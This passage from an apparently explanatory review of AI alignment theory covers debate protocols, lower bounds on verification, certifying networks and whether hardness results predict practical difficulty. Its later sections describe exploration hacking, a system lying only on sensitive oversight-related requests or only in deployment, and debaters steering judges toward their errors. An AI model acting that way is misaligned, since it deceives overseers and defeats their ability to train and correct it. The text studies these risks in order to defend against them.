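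Bob first checks how sensitive the conclusion is to errors in the subclaims. If it is too sensitive, Alice loses immediately. Otherwise, Bob picks a subclaim at random, and Alice has to defend her answer to it in the same way. At the last level, a person judges the chosen subclaim, and Alice loses if her answer was wrong.

Suppose Alice lists 66 of 99 papers as supporting a claim, and the claim is true if most of the 99 support it. If the claim is false, at most 49 papers support it, so at least 17 of her 66 do not. If Bob checks one of the 66 at random, he has at least a 1 in 4 chance of picking a paper that doesn't support the claim.

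A person may not be able to judge a whole paper directly, so Alice might have to split that subclaim too. If each of three levels gives Bob a 1 in 4 chance, he catches the lie with probability at least 1/64. If they repeat the debate 300 times, the chance that he misses the lie every time is under 1 per cent. This takes 300 human judgments, while an exhaustive search would have to check 99³, or 970,299, subclaims at the bottom level.

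If Alice says that 50 of the 99 papers support the claim, being wrong about just one of those 50 would overturn the majority. Bob might have only a 1 in 50 chance of picking that paper, or 1 in 125,000 if the argument has three such levels. He therefore objects that the argument is too sensitive to a single error, and Alice loses even if exactly 50 papers do support the claim.

### How Bob chooses what to check

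For a majority vote, Bob can choose evenly among the papers that Alice says support her claim. For other rules, he may need to check some subclaims more often than others. Li and his co-authors work out how often using fractional block sensitivity, a measure from the study of how many queries an algorithm needs.

A sensitive block is a set of answers that would reverse the conclusion if they were all reversed. Bob gives each answer a weight so that every sensitive block has a total weight of at least 1 and the sum of all the weights is as small as possible. That sum is the fractional block sensitivity.

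When Alice says that 66 of 99 papers support her claim, any 17 of those 66 form a sensitive block. Bob gives each of the 66 papers a weight of 1/17, for a total of about 3.9. When she says that 50 of the 99 do, each of the 50 is a sensitive block by itself, so each gets a weight of 1 and the total is 50.

Bob then picks each answer with a probability proportional to its weight. If Alice's conclusion is false, correcting all her false answers would reverse it, so those answers form a sensitive block. Their weights add up to at least 1 out of a total of ρ, so Bob has at least a 1/ρ chance of picking one. Over d levels, his chance of picking a false answer every time is at least 1/ρᵈ.

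Li and his co-authors had shown in the July revision of the earlier paper that this ρ is the number in the definition of stability. The new protocol therefore handles the same kinds of argument as prover-estimator debate.

It also provides stronger guarantees. Bob doesn't need to know which answers are false, or even be able to solve the problem, so Alice gains nothing by hiding a flaw where nobody can find it. Honesty is a dominant strategy, meaning it is each debater's best choice whatever the other does, whereas in prover-estimator debate Bob's winning strategy depends on Alice's.

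The new guarantee is also worst-case, so it holds for every question, not just on average. The July revision, which all four authors also co-wrote, described an average-case analysis as probably necessary, but the new protocol does not need one.

The guarantee still depends on the rule for combining answers. Li and his co-authors assume that people can easily verify that Alice has split her claim properly. In the example, someone would have to check that her 99 papers are a fair sample of the literature and that a majority of papers is a good test of the claim. For a complicated rule, the number of sensitive blocks can grow exponentially with the number of subclaims, so Bob may find it hard to calculate the weights.

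Repetition causes another problem if people make mistakes. An honest Alice has to win all 300 debates, but if the final human judgment is wrong 1 per cent of the time, she has a 95 per cent chance of losing at least one. This can't happen in the theorem, which assumes that human judgment is correct. Developers could allow Alice a few losses, but she would lose about three debates on average, and a liar might lose only about eight. To tell them apart reliably, developers would need more debates or more accurate judges.

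### The limit of black-box judgment

Li and colleagues also prove that no protocol can do much better if it can use human judgment only by asking questions and receiving answers. They treat Bob and the judge as a single checker who can see Alice's whole tree of subclaims and question her without limit. If every step has a fractional block sensitivity of at least ρ, the checker needs on the order of ρᵈ human judgments to reach the right verdict reliably.

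With ρ = 4 and three levels, a checker needs at least 63 judgments to be right 99 per cent of the time. The 300 repetitions in the example are less than five times that minimum.

The proof resembles the argument about closed boxes. If the checker asks too few questions, some set of answers would reverse the conclusion if changed, but the checker will probably never look at them. If two people disagree only about those answers, Alice's claim is true according to one and false according to the other, but the checker usually hears the same answers from both and so gives the same verdict.

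Doubly-efficient debate is consistent with this limit even though its judge asks only one question, because the lower bound also counts the human judgments that Bob predicts. To find Alice's mistake in a tree with 970,299 subclaims at the bottom, Bob might have to predict the human judgment on every one.

The proof assumes that any combination of human answers is possible, so the answer to one question gives no information about the answer to another. Real human judgments have much more structure. A lawyer who objects to one ambiguous clause will probably object to a similar one elsewhere in the contract.

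Li and his co-authors conclude that debate can't handle a wider class of problems until researchers relax the black-box assumption. Researchers would need something like the source code of human judgment to use the methods behind IP = PSPACE, which seems implausible. But a weaker assumption about how people's judgments relate to one another might be enough. Bob might also be able to exploit the limits on Alice's own computation, although nobody has shown how.

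### Protocols with a single prover

Chen, Kalai and Xi use additional structure to do without Bob. They object that debate requires two AI systems with equal abilities and the right incentives, one of which must be truthful. A single prover can't convince a judge about every computation with an oracle, but they identify two cases in which it can.

In the first, the computation is robust, meaning its result stays the same if a small fraction of the human answers are wrong. Alice lists every question and answer and sends the judge a short cryptographic fingerprint of the list so she can't change it later. She then proves that these answers lead to her conclusion. The judge picks entries at random, asks Alice to reveal them, and checks her answers with a person.

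If the result can withstand errors in 1 per cent of the answers, the judge checks 200 entries. A list with a higher error rate has at most a 13 per cent chance of passing, and repeating the protocol lowers this further. This version works only against a liar who can't break the cryptography. Chen and colleagues also give a version that works against a liar with unlimited computation, but it takes more work to run.

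Robustness is a special case of low fractional block sensitivity, and it is less efficient in the example with 99 papers. A judge who picks at random from all 99 has a 17 per cent chance of finding a false answer, while Bob has a 26 per cent chance because he checks only the 66 that Alice says support her claim. Alice also has to carry out the whole computation, which everyone must have specified in advance, whereas in Li's protocol she can split up her argument as the debate proceeds.

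In the second case, Chen and her co-authors replace the robustness requirement with the assumption that the oracle's answers follow a low-degree polynomial. Two different low-degree polynomials disagree at almost every point in a large enough range, so if Alice lies about even one answer, a single check at a random point will almost certainly expose her. This doesn't contradict the lower bound, because a polynomial's values at some points constrain its values at others.

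A database can serve as such an oracle because there is a standard way to extend its entries to a polynomial. Human judgment is much less likely to fit. Even if someone found a suitable polynomial, a random point on it probably wouldn't correspond to a question a person could answer. Chen and her co-authors see the result as a first step towards oracles that a simple machine-learning model could learn to predict.

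In both cases, the judge must have a description of the computation and lacks only the time to carry it out. Chen and her co-authors leave open how to verify an AI system's work on a task that nobody knows how to do.

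## Does a hardness proof predict difficulty in practice?

A worst-case proof establishes that hard cases exist, but not that developers will meet them. The lower bound for debate allows any combination of human answers, and Nayebi's lower bound for agreement allows any objectives and starting beliefs. Real judgments and objectives make up a small part of what these bounds allow.

### From ideal agents to real ones

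Nayebi calls his model of perfect reasoners a "best-case" scenario and concludes that whatever is inefficient in it is something to avoid in practice.

A lower bound proved for ideal agents also holds for real agents if the task stays the same. Ideal agents could hold any conversation that real agents could, so if ideal agents must exchange at least a million bits to complete a task, real agents must too.

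The task in a hardness proof usually differs from the tasks that arise in practice. The general lower bound in *Intrinsic Barriers and Practical Pathways for Human-AI Alignment* is a claim that "there exist" objectives, states and starting beliefs for which every protocol needs at least as many bits as the bound specifies. It assumes agents that are as capable as possible and a task that is as hard as possible. Real agents are less capable, which makes agreement harder, but real tasks may have more structure, which makes it easier. The theorem doesn't determine which difference matters more.

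Structure among the objectives can greatly reduce the communication needed for agreement. With two agents, 2³⁰ unrelated objectives (about a billion) and ε = 0.01, Nayebi's formula gives about 29 billion bits. Suppose instead that every score is a weighted average of the same 20 numbers, with weights that everyone knows. Alice knows ten of the numbers and Rob knows the other ten. If each reports their ten to within a hundredth, they exchange about 130 bits and agree on all billion scores. Even if noise and misunderstanding made them send a thousand times as much, they would need only about 130,000 bits.

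Nayebi doesn't deny this. He calls his result a "No-Free-Lunch" principle, but says it doesn't rule out success and "simply forces wise menu choices". He lists protocols that exploit structure as a main direction for future work. On this view, a lower bound is useful because any method that beats it must use something the proof leaves out.

In the closed-box example, a machine normally has to open every box to rule out a 1, but if someone has sorted the boxes so that any 1s come last, it only has to open the last box. The proof fails for sorted boxes because the contents of one box limit the contents of the others. Anyone who wants to beat the bound therefore knows to look for relationships between boxes.

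This is a good defence of proving lower bounds, but it gives up the claim that they predict how hard alignment will be. To predict that, researchers would have to find out how closely real objectives are related, which they can do only by studying people and AI systems.

### Easy and hard cases of the same problem

Satisfiability, or SAT, is the standard example of a problem that is hard in theory and often manageable in practice. The problem is to decide whether some choice of true and false for the variables in a logical formula makes the whole formula true. SAT is NP-hard, and nobody knows a method that solves it for every formula in polynomial time. Yet engineers routinely use programs called SAT solvers to check chip designs and software, sometimes on formulas with millions of variables.

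A typical solver guesses the value of a variable and follows the consequences. When it reaches a contradiction, it works out which guesses caused it and never tries that combination again. This works well on formulas from chip designs, where a contradiction often involves only a few variables, so each contradiction rules out a huge number of combinations.

Some kinds of formula are always easy to solve. Guerzhoy (2024), in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, gives the example of 2-SAT, in which each condition involves at most two variables. The condition "x or y" means that if x is false, y must be true, and if y is false, x must be true. An algorithm can follow these links from variable to variable. The formula has no solution only if making some variable true forces it to be false, and making it false forces it to be true. Every 2-SAT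 formula is also a SAT formula, so the NP-hardness of SAT doesn't show that any particular formula is difficult.

Success on large formulas doesn't guarantee success on small ones, though. The claim that 21 pigeons can fit into 20 holes, one to a hole, can be written as a formula with only 420 variables, one for each pairing of a pigeon with a hole. A person can see at once, by counting, that the claim is false, but a standard solver may never finish, because its style of reasoning needs exponentially many steps to prove this.

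Cryptographers deliberately choose hard cases. Half of all whole numbers are even, so a number picked at random is often easy to start factoring. RSA keys instead use products of two large random primes, and cryptographers believe that nearly all of these are infeasible to factor on ordinary computers. This belief is about average cases, and even a proof that P and NP differ wouldn't establish it.

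Whether alignment is more like chip design or cryptography depends on where the cases come from. Most people who give an AI system an objective want it to understand them, just as engineers want their chips to work, so neither group has a reason to make the problem obscure. A system that had learned to conceal its aims would be more like a cipher, although nobody has shown that training produces anything as hard to analyse. Developers who assume that their cases resemble chip designs need some evidence that no adversary is choosing them.

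### Certifying a system for every input

Hardness results also bear on whether anyone could check that a finished system is aligned. In *No Certificate for Alignment*, an unreviewed paper, the independent researcher Agarwal (2026) argues that if a system must behave well on unrestricted inputs, a procedure for checking its alignment can have any two of three properties but not all three. The properties are soundness (it never certifies a misaligned system), completeness (it never rejects an aligned one) and running in polynomial time.

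Part of the argument is that certifying a neural network as safe is NP-hard. We can show this by turning a SAT formula into a network with one input for each variable, where 1 means true and 0 means false. The neurons compute each "and", "or" and "not", so that the network outputs 1 exactly when the formula is true, and extra neurons screen out inputs other than 0 and 1. If an output of 1 means catastrophe, the network is safe exactly when no assignment of true and false makes the formula true. A fast procedure that correctly certified every network could therefore solve every SAT problem quickly, which is impossible unless P = NP.

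For systems that can carry out any computation given unlimited memory, Agarwal makes the stronger claim that certification is undecidable, meaning that no algorithm can do it correctly for every such system, however long it runs. This follows from Rice's theorem, which covers any property of what a program computes that some programs have and others don't.

We can build an assistant around any program P. Given a request n characters long, the assistant first runs P for n steps. If P has stopped by then, the assistant deletes the user's files; otherwise, it does its job. This assistant is safe on every request only if P never stops. A perfect safety checker could therefore tell whether any given program ever stops, which Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can do.

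Agarwal acknowledges that undecidability doesn't apply to today's language models, which accept inputs of limited length and calculate with limited precision. In principle, someone could test such a model on every possible input. But if a model reads up to 100,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) from a vocabulary of 50,000, the number of possible inputs has about 470,000 digits.

Agarwal contrasts AI systems with sorting algorithms, which people can prove correct for every list. But Rice's theorem also implies that no algorithm can decide whether an arbitrary program sorts correctly. Programmers can still prove particular sorting programs correct because they write them in a way they can understand. Similarly, the hardness of checking every network doesn't prevent someone from proving that a particular network is safe.

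*The Alignment Trap* (Yao, 2025), which also claims that verifying safety is intractable, gives a good reason to want a guarantee for every input. It explicitly assumes that a safe system must never cause a catastrophe on any input, and argues that the more harm an accident does, the less often society will accept it. If a disaster that kills ten times as many people has to be ten times rarer, the acceptable failure rate falls towards zero as systems become more powerful.

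This supports a strict standard for the system that a developer plans to release. The developer has to certify only one network and has some choice about which. The hardness theorems rule out a procedure that works on every network anyone could build, but the standard doesn't require one. The hardness of checking arbitrary systems isn't enough to establish Yao's conclusion that no AI system can count as safety-critical in the sense engineers use.

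### What a checker is allowed to see

The other part of Agarwal's argument is that a polynomial-time procedure can test only a limited number of inputs, and a system might misbehave on one of the rest. This is the closed-box argument again, which is convincing if the checker can learn about the system only by testing it.

Agarwal's example shows how much depends on that condition. Each system has a threshold between 0 and 1, and outputs 1 for any number above the threshold. A system counts as aligned if its threshold is at most 0.05. Systems with thresholds of 0.04 and 0.06 behave identically except on numbers between the two, so a checker can't tell them apart without testing a number in that range.

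A checker who knows the standard can test 0.05, where the aligned system outputs 1 and the misaligned one outputs 0. A checker who can read the threshold doesn't need to test anything. Agarwal obtains a lower bound for this example by letting an adversary choose the pass mark after the checker has chosen its tests, which isn't how certification usually works.

The general proof has a related problem. It assumes that, for any set of tests, two systems exist that give the same answers but have different alignment scores. It then treats one as passing and the other as failing, although both might pass. Agarwal also argues that the limit on evidence would remain even if P = NP. That seems wrong for a checker that can read the network's weights, because if P = NP, it could verify many properties of the network in polynomial time without relying on tests.

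Agarwal also reports an experiment with a network that has two inputs and 32 hidden neurons. The network was trained to output at least 0.5 throughout a square of inputs. A fast tool called interval bound propagation, which calculates a value that the output can't fall below, certified this for regions covering up to 49 per cent of the square. For regions covering 64 per cent or more, its results were inconclusive.

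The paper presents this as confirmation of the theory, but it is easy to check such a small network completely. Each hidden neuron switches on or off along a straight line, and 32 lines divide the square into at most 529 pieces. Within each piece the output changes linearly, so it is lowest at a corner, and an ordinary laptop could check every corner almost instantly. The experiment shows that one quick tool makes loose estimates. Checking becomes hard for networks with many inputs, because the number of pieces can then grow exponentially.

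### Ways to get a weaker or easier guarantee

Agarwal argues that developers should say which of the three properties they have given up and what the remaining guarantee covers. If they can wait, they can use exact solvers, which are sound and complete for certain properties but may take exponential time. These solvers are practical for parts such as embedded controllers and small classifiers.

Developers can also restrict the inputs that a certificate covers. A certificate for a robot arm might cover only objects under five kilograms in a well-lit room. Agarwal warns that ensuring the chosen region includes the inputs the system will meet in use may be harder than verifying the system within that region. Verification also remains NP-hard even on bounded regions, so a fast and sound tool will sometimes fail to produce an answer.

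A probabilistic guarantee requires far less. If a system passes 3,000 tests drawn at random, a developer can be 95 per cent confident that it fails on fewer than about 1 in 1,000 inputs of the same kind. For a limit of one in a million, the developer would need about three million tests without a failure. Both figures depend on someone being able to recognise a failure. Agarwal points out that developers cannot measure alignment directly and have to use substitutes, such as a reward model's score, whose errors nobody can formally bound.

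Developers can also build systems to be easy to check. If the network in Agarwal's experiment had no negative weights, its output would never fall when an input rose, so it would be lowest at the corner of the square where both inputs are lowest. A single test at that corner would certify the whole square, and one test would still be enough with a million inputs. But such a network can't represent a rule like "stop if the temperature is too high or too low".

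This trade-off is probably the most important practical issue the hardness results raise. A simple filter that lets an AI system run only commands from an approved list of 50 might be easy to verify, however complicated the system is. But the filter protects people only if no sequence of those commands can do serious harm, and it may prevent the system from doing much of the work people want from it.

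### Is human-like AI intractable to learn?

A hardness theorem could suggest that the AI systems will never exist. In *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*, van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024) argue that nobody can produce human-like AI by machine learning in a realistic amount of time. They conclude that any system built in the next few decades is "astronomically unlikely" to be anything like a human mind.

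"Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science" describes an imaginary engineer, Dr Ingenia, who can draw as many examples as she likes of what people do in different situations. Her data contain no errors, and she can use any learning method, including ones nobody has invented. She knows that some program of limited size behaves as people do, and she has to find a program that is at least slightly human-like.

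The standard for success is very low. Suppose there are 1,000 possible behaviours, and people might choose any of ten in a given situation. A program that picks at random will choose a human-like behaviour 1 per cent of the time. Dr Ingenia succeeds if her program does better than this by a margin that doesn't shrink too fast as situations become more complex. She doesn't have to produce such a program every time she tries.

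The proof relies on a problem called Perfect-vs-Chance. The input is a set of example questions with yes-or-no answers, with a guarantee that either a small, efficient program predicts every answer or no small program does noticeably better than a coin flip. The task is to find out which. Shuichi Hirahara proved in 2022 that this task is intractable under standard assumptions, even though the two possibilities look very different.

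Suppose Dr Ingenia had a fast learning method. Someone could give it the examples from Perfect-vs-Chance, run it several times and test each resulting program on fresh examples. If the best program clearly beat a coin flip, a perfect program must exist. Otherwise, a perfect program almost certainly doesn't exist. The learning method would therefore solve an intractable problem, so van Rooij and her co-authors conclude that no such method exists.

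"Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science" also says that because Dr Ingenia's conditions are so favourable, the theorem gives a reliable lower bound on the difficulty of the real task. Nayebi makes the same inference, that what is hard under ideal conditions must be harder in reality.

### The assumption about the data

Guerzhoy replies that the proof changes the task. The paper starts with examples drawn from human behaviour, but the proof lets them come from any source that an efficient program could imitate. The theorem therefore shows that no fast method can learn from every such source, which researchers have known in general terms since the 1980s. It doesn't show that human behaviour is one of the hard sources.

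He points out that the same proof would apply to much simpler tasks. If we replaced "human behaviour" with "whether a picture's average brightness is above the midpoint", the mathematics wouldn't change. The proof would then seem to show that no machine can learn to tell bright pictures from dark ones, which is plainly false.

Human behaviour is also highly structured. Chess players make legal moves, and people rarely write strings of random characters. Guerzhoy contrasts this with a cryptographic hash function, which scrambles its input so thoroughly that examples of its outputs hardly help predict the next one. The proof allows data like those outputs, but nobody has shown that human behaviour resembles them in any important way.

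Learning methods can exploit such structure through their inductive biases, which are built-in preferences for some patterns over others. For example, a convolutional network suits natural images because it applies the same small filters across the whole picture. A method whose biases suit the source that matters doesn't have to learn equally well from every possible source. Children provide some evidence that suitable biases exist, since they learn to behave like the people around them within a few years, though they start with brains that evolution shaped over a very long time.

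Someone might try to repair the proof by arguing that people can carry out any algorithm, so human behaviour includes the output of hash functions. Guerzhoy answers that people have limited memory and would need to write down their intermediate steps. Learning may become much easier if the data include those steps or the instructions people follow. If something essential is missing, such as a cipher's secret key, learning may be impossible, but we wouldn't learn much about human thought from that.

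This objection seems decisive against the theorem as a result about human-like AI. Dr Ingenia's conditions are ideal in some ways, but she also has to cope with data that may be far harder to learn from than human behaviour, so, as Guerzhoy says, the result is not a lower bound on the difficulty of her task. He also makes clear that he hasn't proved that learning human behaviour is tractable, and it might still be intractable for some other reason.

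### What recent progress shows

The theorem describes what happens as situations become more complex without limit. The success of recent AI systems at any particular level of complexity can't refute it, because they could still fail at higher levels. For the same reason, the theorem can't support a forecast about the next few decades. The exponentially growing computation might become infeasible next year, or only at a level of complexity that no human situation reaches.

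Progress in AI does count against the predictions that van Rooij and her co-authors drew from the hardness proof. They wrote that the performance of AI systems "cannot scale up" and that the systems would remain wrong in exponentially many situations. Since then, AI systems have become able to complete tasks many times longer on their own and have contributed original research in mathematics. We would expect this if the data people produce have structure that learning methods can exploit.

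Completing a day's work doesn't show that a program thinks as people do, because it can use a method no person would use and make mistakes no person would make. Van Rooij and colleagues predict that careful tests will keep exposing such differences, and they may be right. But they write that anyone who finds an AI system very human-like isn't testing it critically enough. If they treat every success as a sign of poor testing, it is hard to see what evidence could change their minds.

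Researchers still disagree about how much AI systems resemble human learners. *The New Associationism* (2026) asks what today's systems would teach us about human learning if they turned out to be good models of it, though it accepts that they differ profoundly from human minds in how they are trained and how they function.

For AI safety, what a system can do matters more than how closely it resembles a human. A system could be better than people at finding weaknesses in software without having anything like a human mind. So even a correct proof that human-like AI is intractable would not remove the need for guarantees about powerful systems.

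### Questions to ask about a hardness result

A hardness theorem may apply to one contrived input, every input, or most inputs from a stated distribution. Difficulty in practice can also depend on what chooses the inputs. A method that works on ordinary requests may fail if an attacker, or the AI system itself, looks for the requests that the method handles worst.

Whether a hardness proof predicts difficulty in practice depends partly on which methods it covers. A lower bound on testing doesn't apply to someone who can read a network's weights. A proof that no single procedure works on every system doesn't rule out a procedure designed for one kind of system, or a developer designing a system and its proof of safety together.

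Whether a hardness proof predicts difficulty in practice depends partly on how good a solution has to be. Finding the shortest route that visits a set of cities is NP-hard, but if the direct road between two cities is never longer than a detour, a fast algorithm can always find a route at most 50 per cent longer than the shortest. Some problems remain hard even when an approximate answer is enough, so a reader has to check whether the theorem covers the standard that people need. An error of 50 per cent might be acceptable for a delivery van and disastrous for a system that controls a power station.

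Hardness proofs differ in which unproven conjectures they depend on. Nayebi's general lower bound and the proof that safety is undecidable depend on none. The NP-hardness of certification is an obstacle only if P and NP differ, and the theorem about Dr Ingenia needs the stronger assumption that no fast randomised algorithm solves every problem in NP. Cryptography needs even stronger assumptions. If someone found a practical algorithm for SAT that always worked, developers could verify networks that are now far too large to check, but attackers could break most of the encryption that protects those networks.

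## Does a proved winning strategy tell us what training will produce?

In chess, either one side can force a win or both sides can force a draw. This is easy to prove, but nobody knows which is true, and the proof doesn't help anyone choose a move. The theorems about debate have a similar limit. They show that an honest debater has a strategy that does well, but developers produce debaters by training, which may not find that strategy. Even if it does, the system may stop following the strategy once people rely on its answers.

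Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025), in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, separate four claims that a developer would have to establish: training came close to an equilibrium, debaters near the equilibrium are mostly honest, the system stays honest in use, and the remaining errors can't do unacceptable harm. The theorems about debate protocols support only the second claim.

### Learning what convinces the judge

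Lechner, Pathak and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate*, object that theorists have largely ignored that debate is a training method. Earlier work by Xinyi Chen, Gon Buzaglo and their co-authors showed that debaters who play the same game many times, with a subroutine that finds good replies, can approach an equilibrium on average. But that work assumed that the equilibrium answer is correct and did not require the debaters to learn how the judge decides.

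Lechner and her co-authors make this the central problem. In each round, the debaters receive a yes-or-no question. A Proposer chooses an answer and argues for it, a Responder argues against it, and the judge gives a verdict. The debaters make a mistake when the Proposer's answer is wrong, but they are told only the verdict, which may be wrong if they argued badly.

The debaters know a set of possible judges but not which one they have. Good arguments can lead each judge to that judge's own correct answer on every question. If the debaters knew exactly how their judge responds to arguments, they could work out all the correct answers, so that is all they have to learn in this model.

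Lechner and colleagues choose this model because they think AI's advantage over people will come more from what it has learned than from raw computation. If a quantum Turing machine can efficiently simulate any physical computer, even a superhuman AI system probably can't solve the worst cases of NP-hard problems, let alone PSPACE-hard ones. AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, seems to solve a very hard problem, but they suggest it does so by learning regularities in the proteins that nature produces.

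This is a good objection to the 2018 theorem as a description of real debaters. It's weaker against doubly-efficient debate, whose honest debater needs only polynomial time. A system that can do a year of human reasoning in an hour has a large computational advantage without solving any NP-hard problem. But doubly-efficient debate assumes the debaters can already predict human judgment, which Lechner's debaters have to learn.

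### Competing and cooperating debaters

Suppose the debaters get the same question every round, and the correct answer is yes. The Proposer has two arguments. If it uses the strong one, the judge says yes regardless of what the Responder does. If it uses the weak one, the judge believes whatever the Responder says.

The Proposer might start by answering no with the weak argument. If the Responder accepts this, the judge says no and the Proposer wins. The Proposer then has no reason to change its answer, so it's wrong in every later round. A Proposer that picks its first answer and argument at random has a 1 in 4 chance of starting this way, so over 1,000 rounds the debaters would make at least 250 mistakes on average.

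The usual worst-case standard allows a Responder to agree with its opponent, because it counts the Responder's losses against the best possible Proposer, who always wins. Every Responder therefore does equally badly, including one that never objects. Lechner and her co-authors suggest measuring regret instead, which for the Responder means counting only the losses it could have avoided. A Responder with no regret objects whenever an objection would win, and the expected number of mistakes in this example falls to at most 1.5.

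The paper then gives an example where competing debaters can fail even by this standard. The judge announces the correct answer to one particular question whatever the debaters say. The correct answer to every other question is no, and the debaters know this, but the Proposer has to guess which of two arguments will convince the judge. Against a good Responder, the Proposer loses half of those debates.

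Cooperating debaters make at most one mistake here, because they hear the judge's answer to the special question once and repeat it from then on. A competing Proposer can answer the special question at random every time and still have the smallest possible worst-case regret, because the other questions could have caused just as much regret. If the special question comes up every round, this Proposer is wrong about half the time, however long training lasts.

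This example shows that a debater can meet a worst-case standard while ignoring obvious feedback. That is a narrower conclusion than the one Lechner and her co-authors suggest when they describe it as a case where adversarial debaters can't learn. A competing Proposer could repeat the judge's last answer to the special question, which would limit it to one mistake at most without raising its worst-case regret. Real training would reward the Proposer for copying the judge, so the example gives little reason to expect training to produce a debater that ignores feedback.

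For cooperating debaters, the debate learning dimension, d, is the number of mistakes that the hardest sequence of questions and verdicts can force on the best deterministic strategy. The debaters never hear the true answers, so they have to count how many mistakes they would have made under each judge that still fits the verdicts. In the example with the special question, d is 1.

The paper suggests that developers explore training with cooperating agents. But its cooperating debaters both want to minimise mistakes and choose their arguments in good faith. Designers of debate protocols made the debaters compete because they couldn't assume good faith. The results for cooperating debaters are therefore more useful for measuring how much anyone could learn from a judge than for training systems that might be dishonest.

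### Answers that training never sees

A Responder that never objects misses reward it could have won. Reinforcement learning usually corrects this, because training makes a model more likely to repeat what scored well. But training can't reinforce an objection that the model never tries. In exploration hacking, a model withholds good answers so that training can't reinforce them.

Suppose Bob knows an objection that would expose a false argument by Alice. If he uses it in 1 debate out of 100, a training run of 10,000 debates will reward it about 100 times, and he'll soon use it often. If he uses it in only 1 debate out of a million, the run has a 1 per cent chance of rewarding it even once. The developers would then see scores stop improving, as they would at an equilibrium.

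Buhl and colleagues want developers to have an exploration guarantee, meaning evidence that a model couldn't earn much more reward than it does. They see this as easier to define than the absence of scheming, because developers would only have to know whether a better strategy was available to the model, not what its goals are.

Developers could check in several ways whether a trained debater has failed to learn better arguments. A weaker but trusted model could attempt each debate many times, and if its best attempt scored higher than the trained debater, the debater must have missed or avoided something. Developers could also train a separate model to predict how much reward further exploration would bring. However, the trusted model may be unable to find the arguments that matter most, which are the ones only a stronger debater knows.

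Another test is to stop training Alice and continue training Bob against her. In a zero-sum game, no opponent can exploit an equilibrium strategy, so if Alice's score hardly falls, she was probably not holding back. This works only if Bob tries to beat her. If he is a copy of the same model, he may have the same reasons for holding back.

Researchers might also use interpretability to work out whether training stopped improving the model because it reached an equilibrium or because exploration failed. Singular learning theory, a mathematical account of learning that fits neural networks better than the standard theory of convex problems, might help them tell from a network's weights whether some extra training data would greatly increase its reward.

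Buhl and her co-authors strongly expect that developers will need new methods of this kind. They wrote in 2025 that nobody yet knew how to get a robust guarantee. Since then, Jang, Falck and colleagues (2026), in *Exploration Hacking*, have found countermeasures that work on models they trained to resist reinforcement learning, but these countermeasures remain untested on stealthier models.

### A small failure rate in the wrong place

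Even if training goes well, guarantees from learning theory usually allow the system to fail on a small fraction ε of requests, and UK AISI warns that a capable system might choose which ones. If sensitive requests, such as those about how people should supervise the system, make up a share s of the total, the guarantee only limits the failure rate among them to ε/s.

If ε and s are both 1 in 10,000, the system can lie in response to every sensitive request and still meet the guarantee. To guarantee a failure rate below 1 per cent on those requests, the developer would need an overall failure rate below one in a million.

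Developers could increase the share of sensitive requests in training. If these made up a tenth of the training requests, an ε of 1 in 10,000 would limit failures among them to 1 in 1,000. But the developers would have to know which requests are sensitive, and a system that could tell training from real use might lie only in real use.

Buhl and colleagues propose continuing to train the system while people use it, and using it only where a few bad decisions can't do much damage. They cite a bound on how much worse such a system can do in total than an aligned one. The bound is proportional to the most harm one decision can do, the delay before retraining, and the square root of the number of decisions. If the number of decisions rises from 10,000 to a million, the bound on the total loss becomes ten times larger, so the bound on the average loss per decision becomes ten times smaller. The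 bound assumes a perfect training objective, and it is not very reassuring if one decision could cause a catastrophe.

One example is an AI researcher in a data centre with no outside connection. It works for about 12 hours and sends back something like a research paper, and then the developers reset the data centre. The reset limits what the system can do directly, but it wouldn't undo the effects of the paper. One subtle error in a paper about how to supervise the next model could do a lot of harm.

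### When the judge is wrong

Developers also have to consider the judge's errors. Using more judges averages out random errors but can make shared ones worse. If 70 per cent of people share a misconception, the majority of 101 judges will almost always be wrong. UK AISI identifies two sources of systematic error: topics that people reliably get wrong and arguments that reliably mislead them.

A debater can make a judge's systematic errors more frequent by looking for them. People might be wrong about only 1 per cent of the questions that usually come up, but a dishonest debater with some control over which questions reach the judge could steer every debate to questions in that 1 per cent.

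In 2025, Geoffrey Irving and his colleagues at UK AISI proposed that a protocol should report uncertainty whenever errors on an unknown small fraction of questions could reverse the answer. Suppose a conclusion needs support from most of 1,000 human judgments, up to 20 of which may be wrong. The protocol can accept the conclusion if 600 judgments support it, but should report uncertainty if only 510 do.

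A debater who chooses the questions may draw all 1,000 judgments from the part of the subject where people are wrong, so counting possible errors isn't enough. The team asks whether a protocol could block a debater from consulting people about some small set of questions. For example, Bob might be able to rule out such a set without proving that people are wrong about it. An honest Alice would then have to support her conclusion another way.

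A dishonest Bob could rule out the one question that would prove Alice right. Alice can counter this only if her conclusion has enough independent support, a requirement similar to stability in prover-estimator debate. The team's agenda presents such a protocol as an open problem. The protocol would also need an assumption about which questions the "small fraction" refers to, since people who are right about 99 per cent of ordinary questions may do much worse on the unusual ones that a debate between powerful systems would raise.

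### Learning from wrong verdicts

Wrong verdicts cause a further problem in training, because the debaters learn from them. Lechner and colleagues give an example in which every question has the same answer. Each debater has two arguments to choose from, which makes four combinations. On each new question, the judge gives the wrong verdict for one combination, and nobody knows in advance which. If cooperating debaters choose their arguments at random, three quarters of the verdicts will be right, and the debaters can give the answer the judge has reached most often so far. They will make fewer than nine mistakes on average, however many questions they get.

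Now suppose that in a third of the rounds, chosen at random, the judge gives the wrong verdict whatever the debaters argue. The chance of a right verdict is then two thirds of three quarters, which is a half. The verdicts no longer contain information about the answer, so the debaters will be wrong half the time however long they train. If the judge instead told them the answer directly and was wrong a third of the time, most verdicts would still be right and the debaters would soon learn the answer.

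More generally, the paper proves that for every d, there is a set of possible judges for which k wrong verdicts can force on the order of dk mistakes. The proof for d = 10 uses an example with one fixed question and 40 possible arguments. Either the answer is no and the judge always says no, or the answer is yes and the judge says yes only after hearing one crucial argument.

Cooperating debaters can try two arguments per round, so with a reliable judge they need 20 rounds to try all 40. If they alternate between answering yes and no, they make ten mistakes. But if the judge might fail to recognise the crucial argument the first 50 times they try it, they would have to try every argument 51 times, which takes 1,020 rounds and leads to 510 mistakes.

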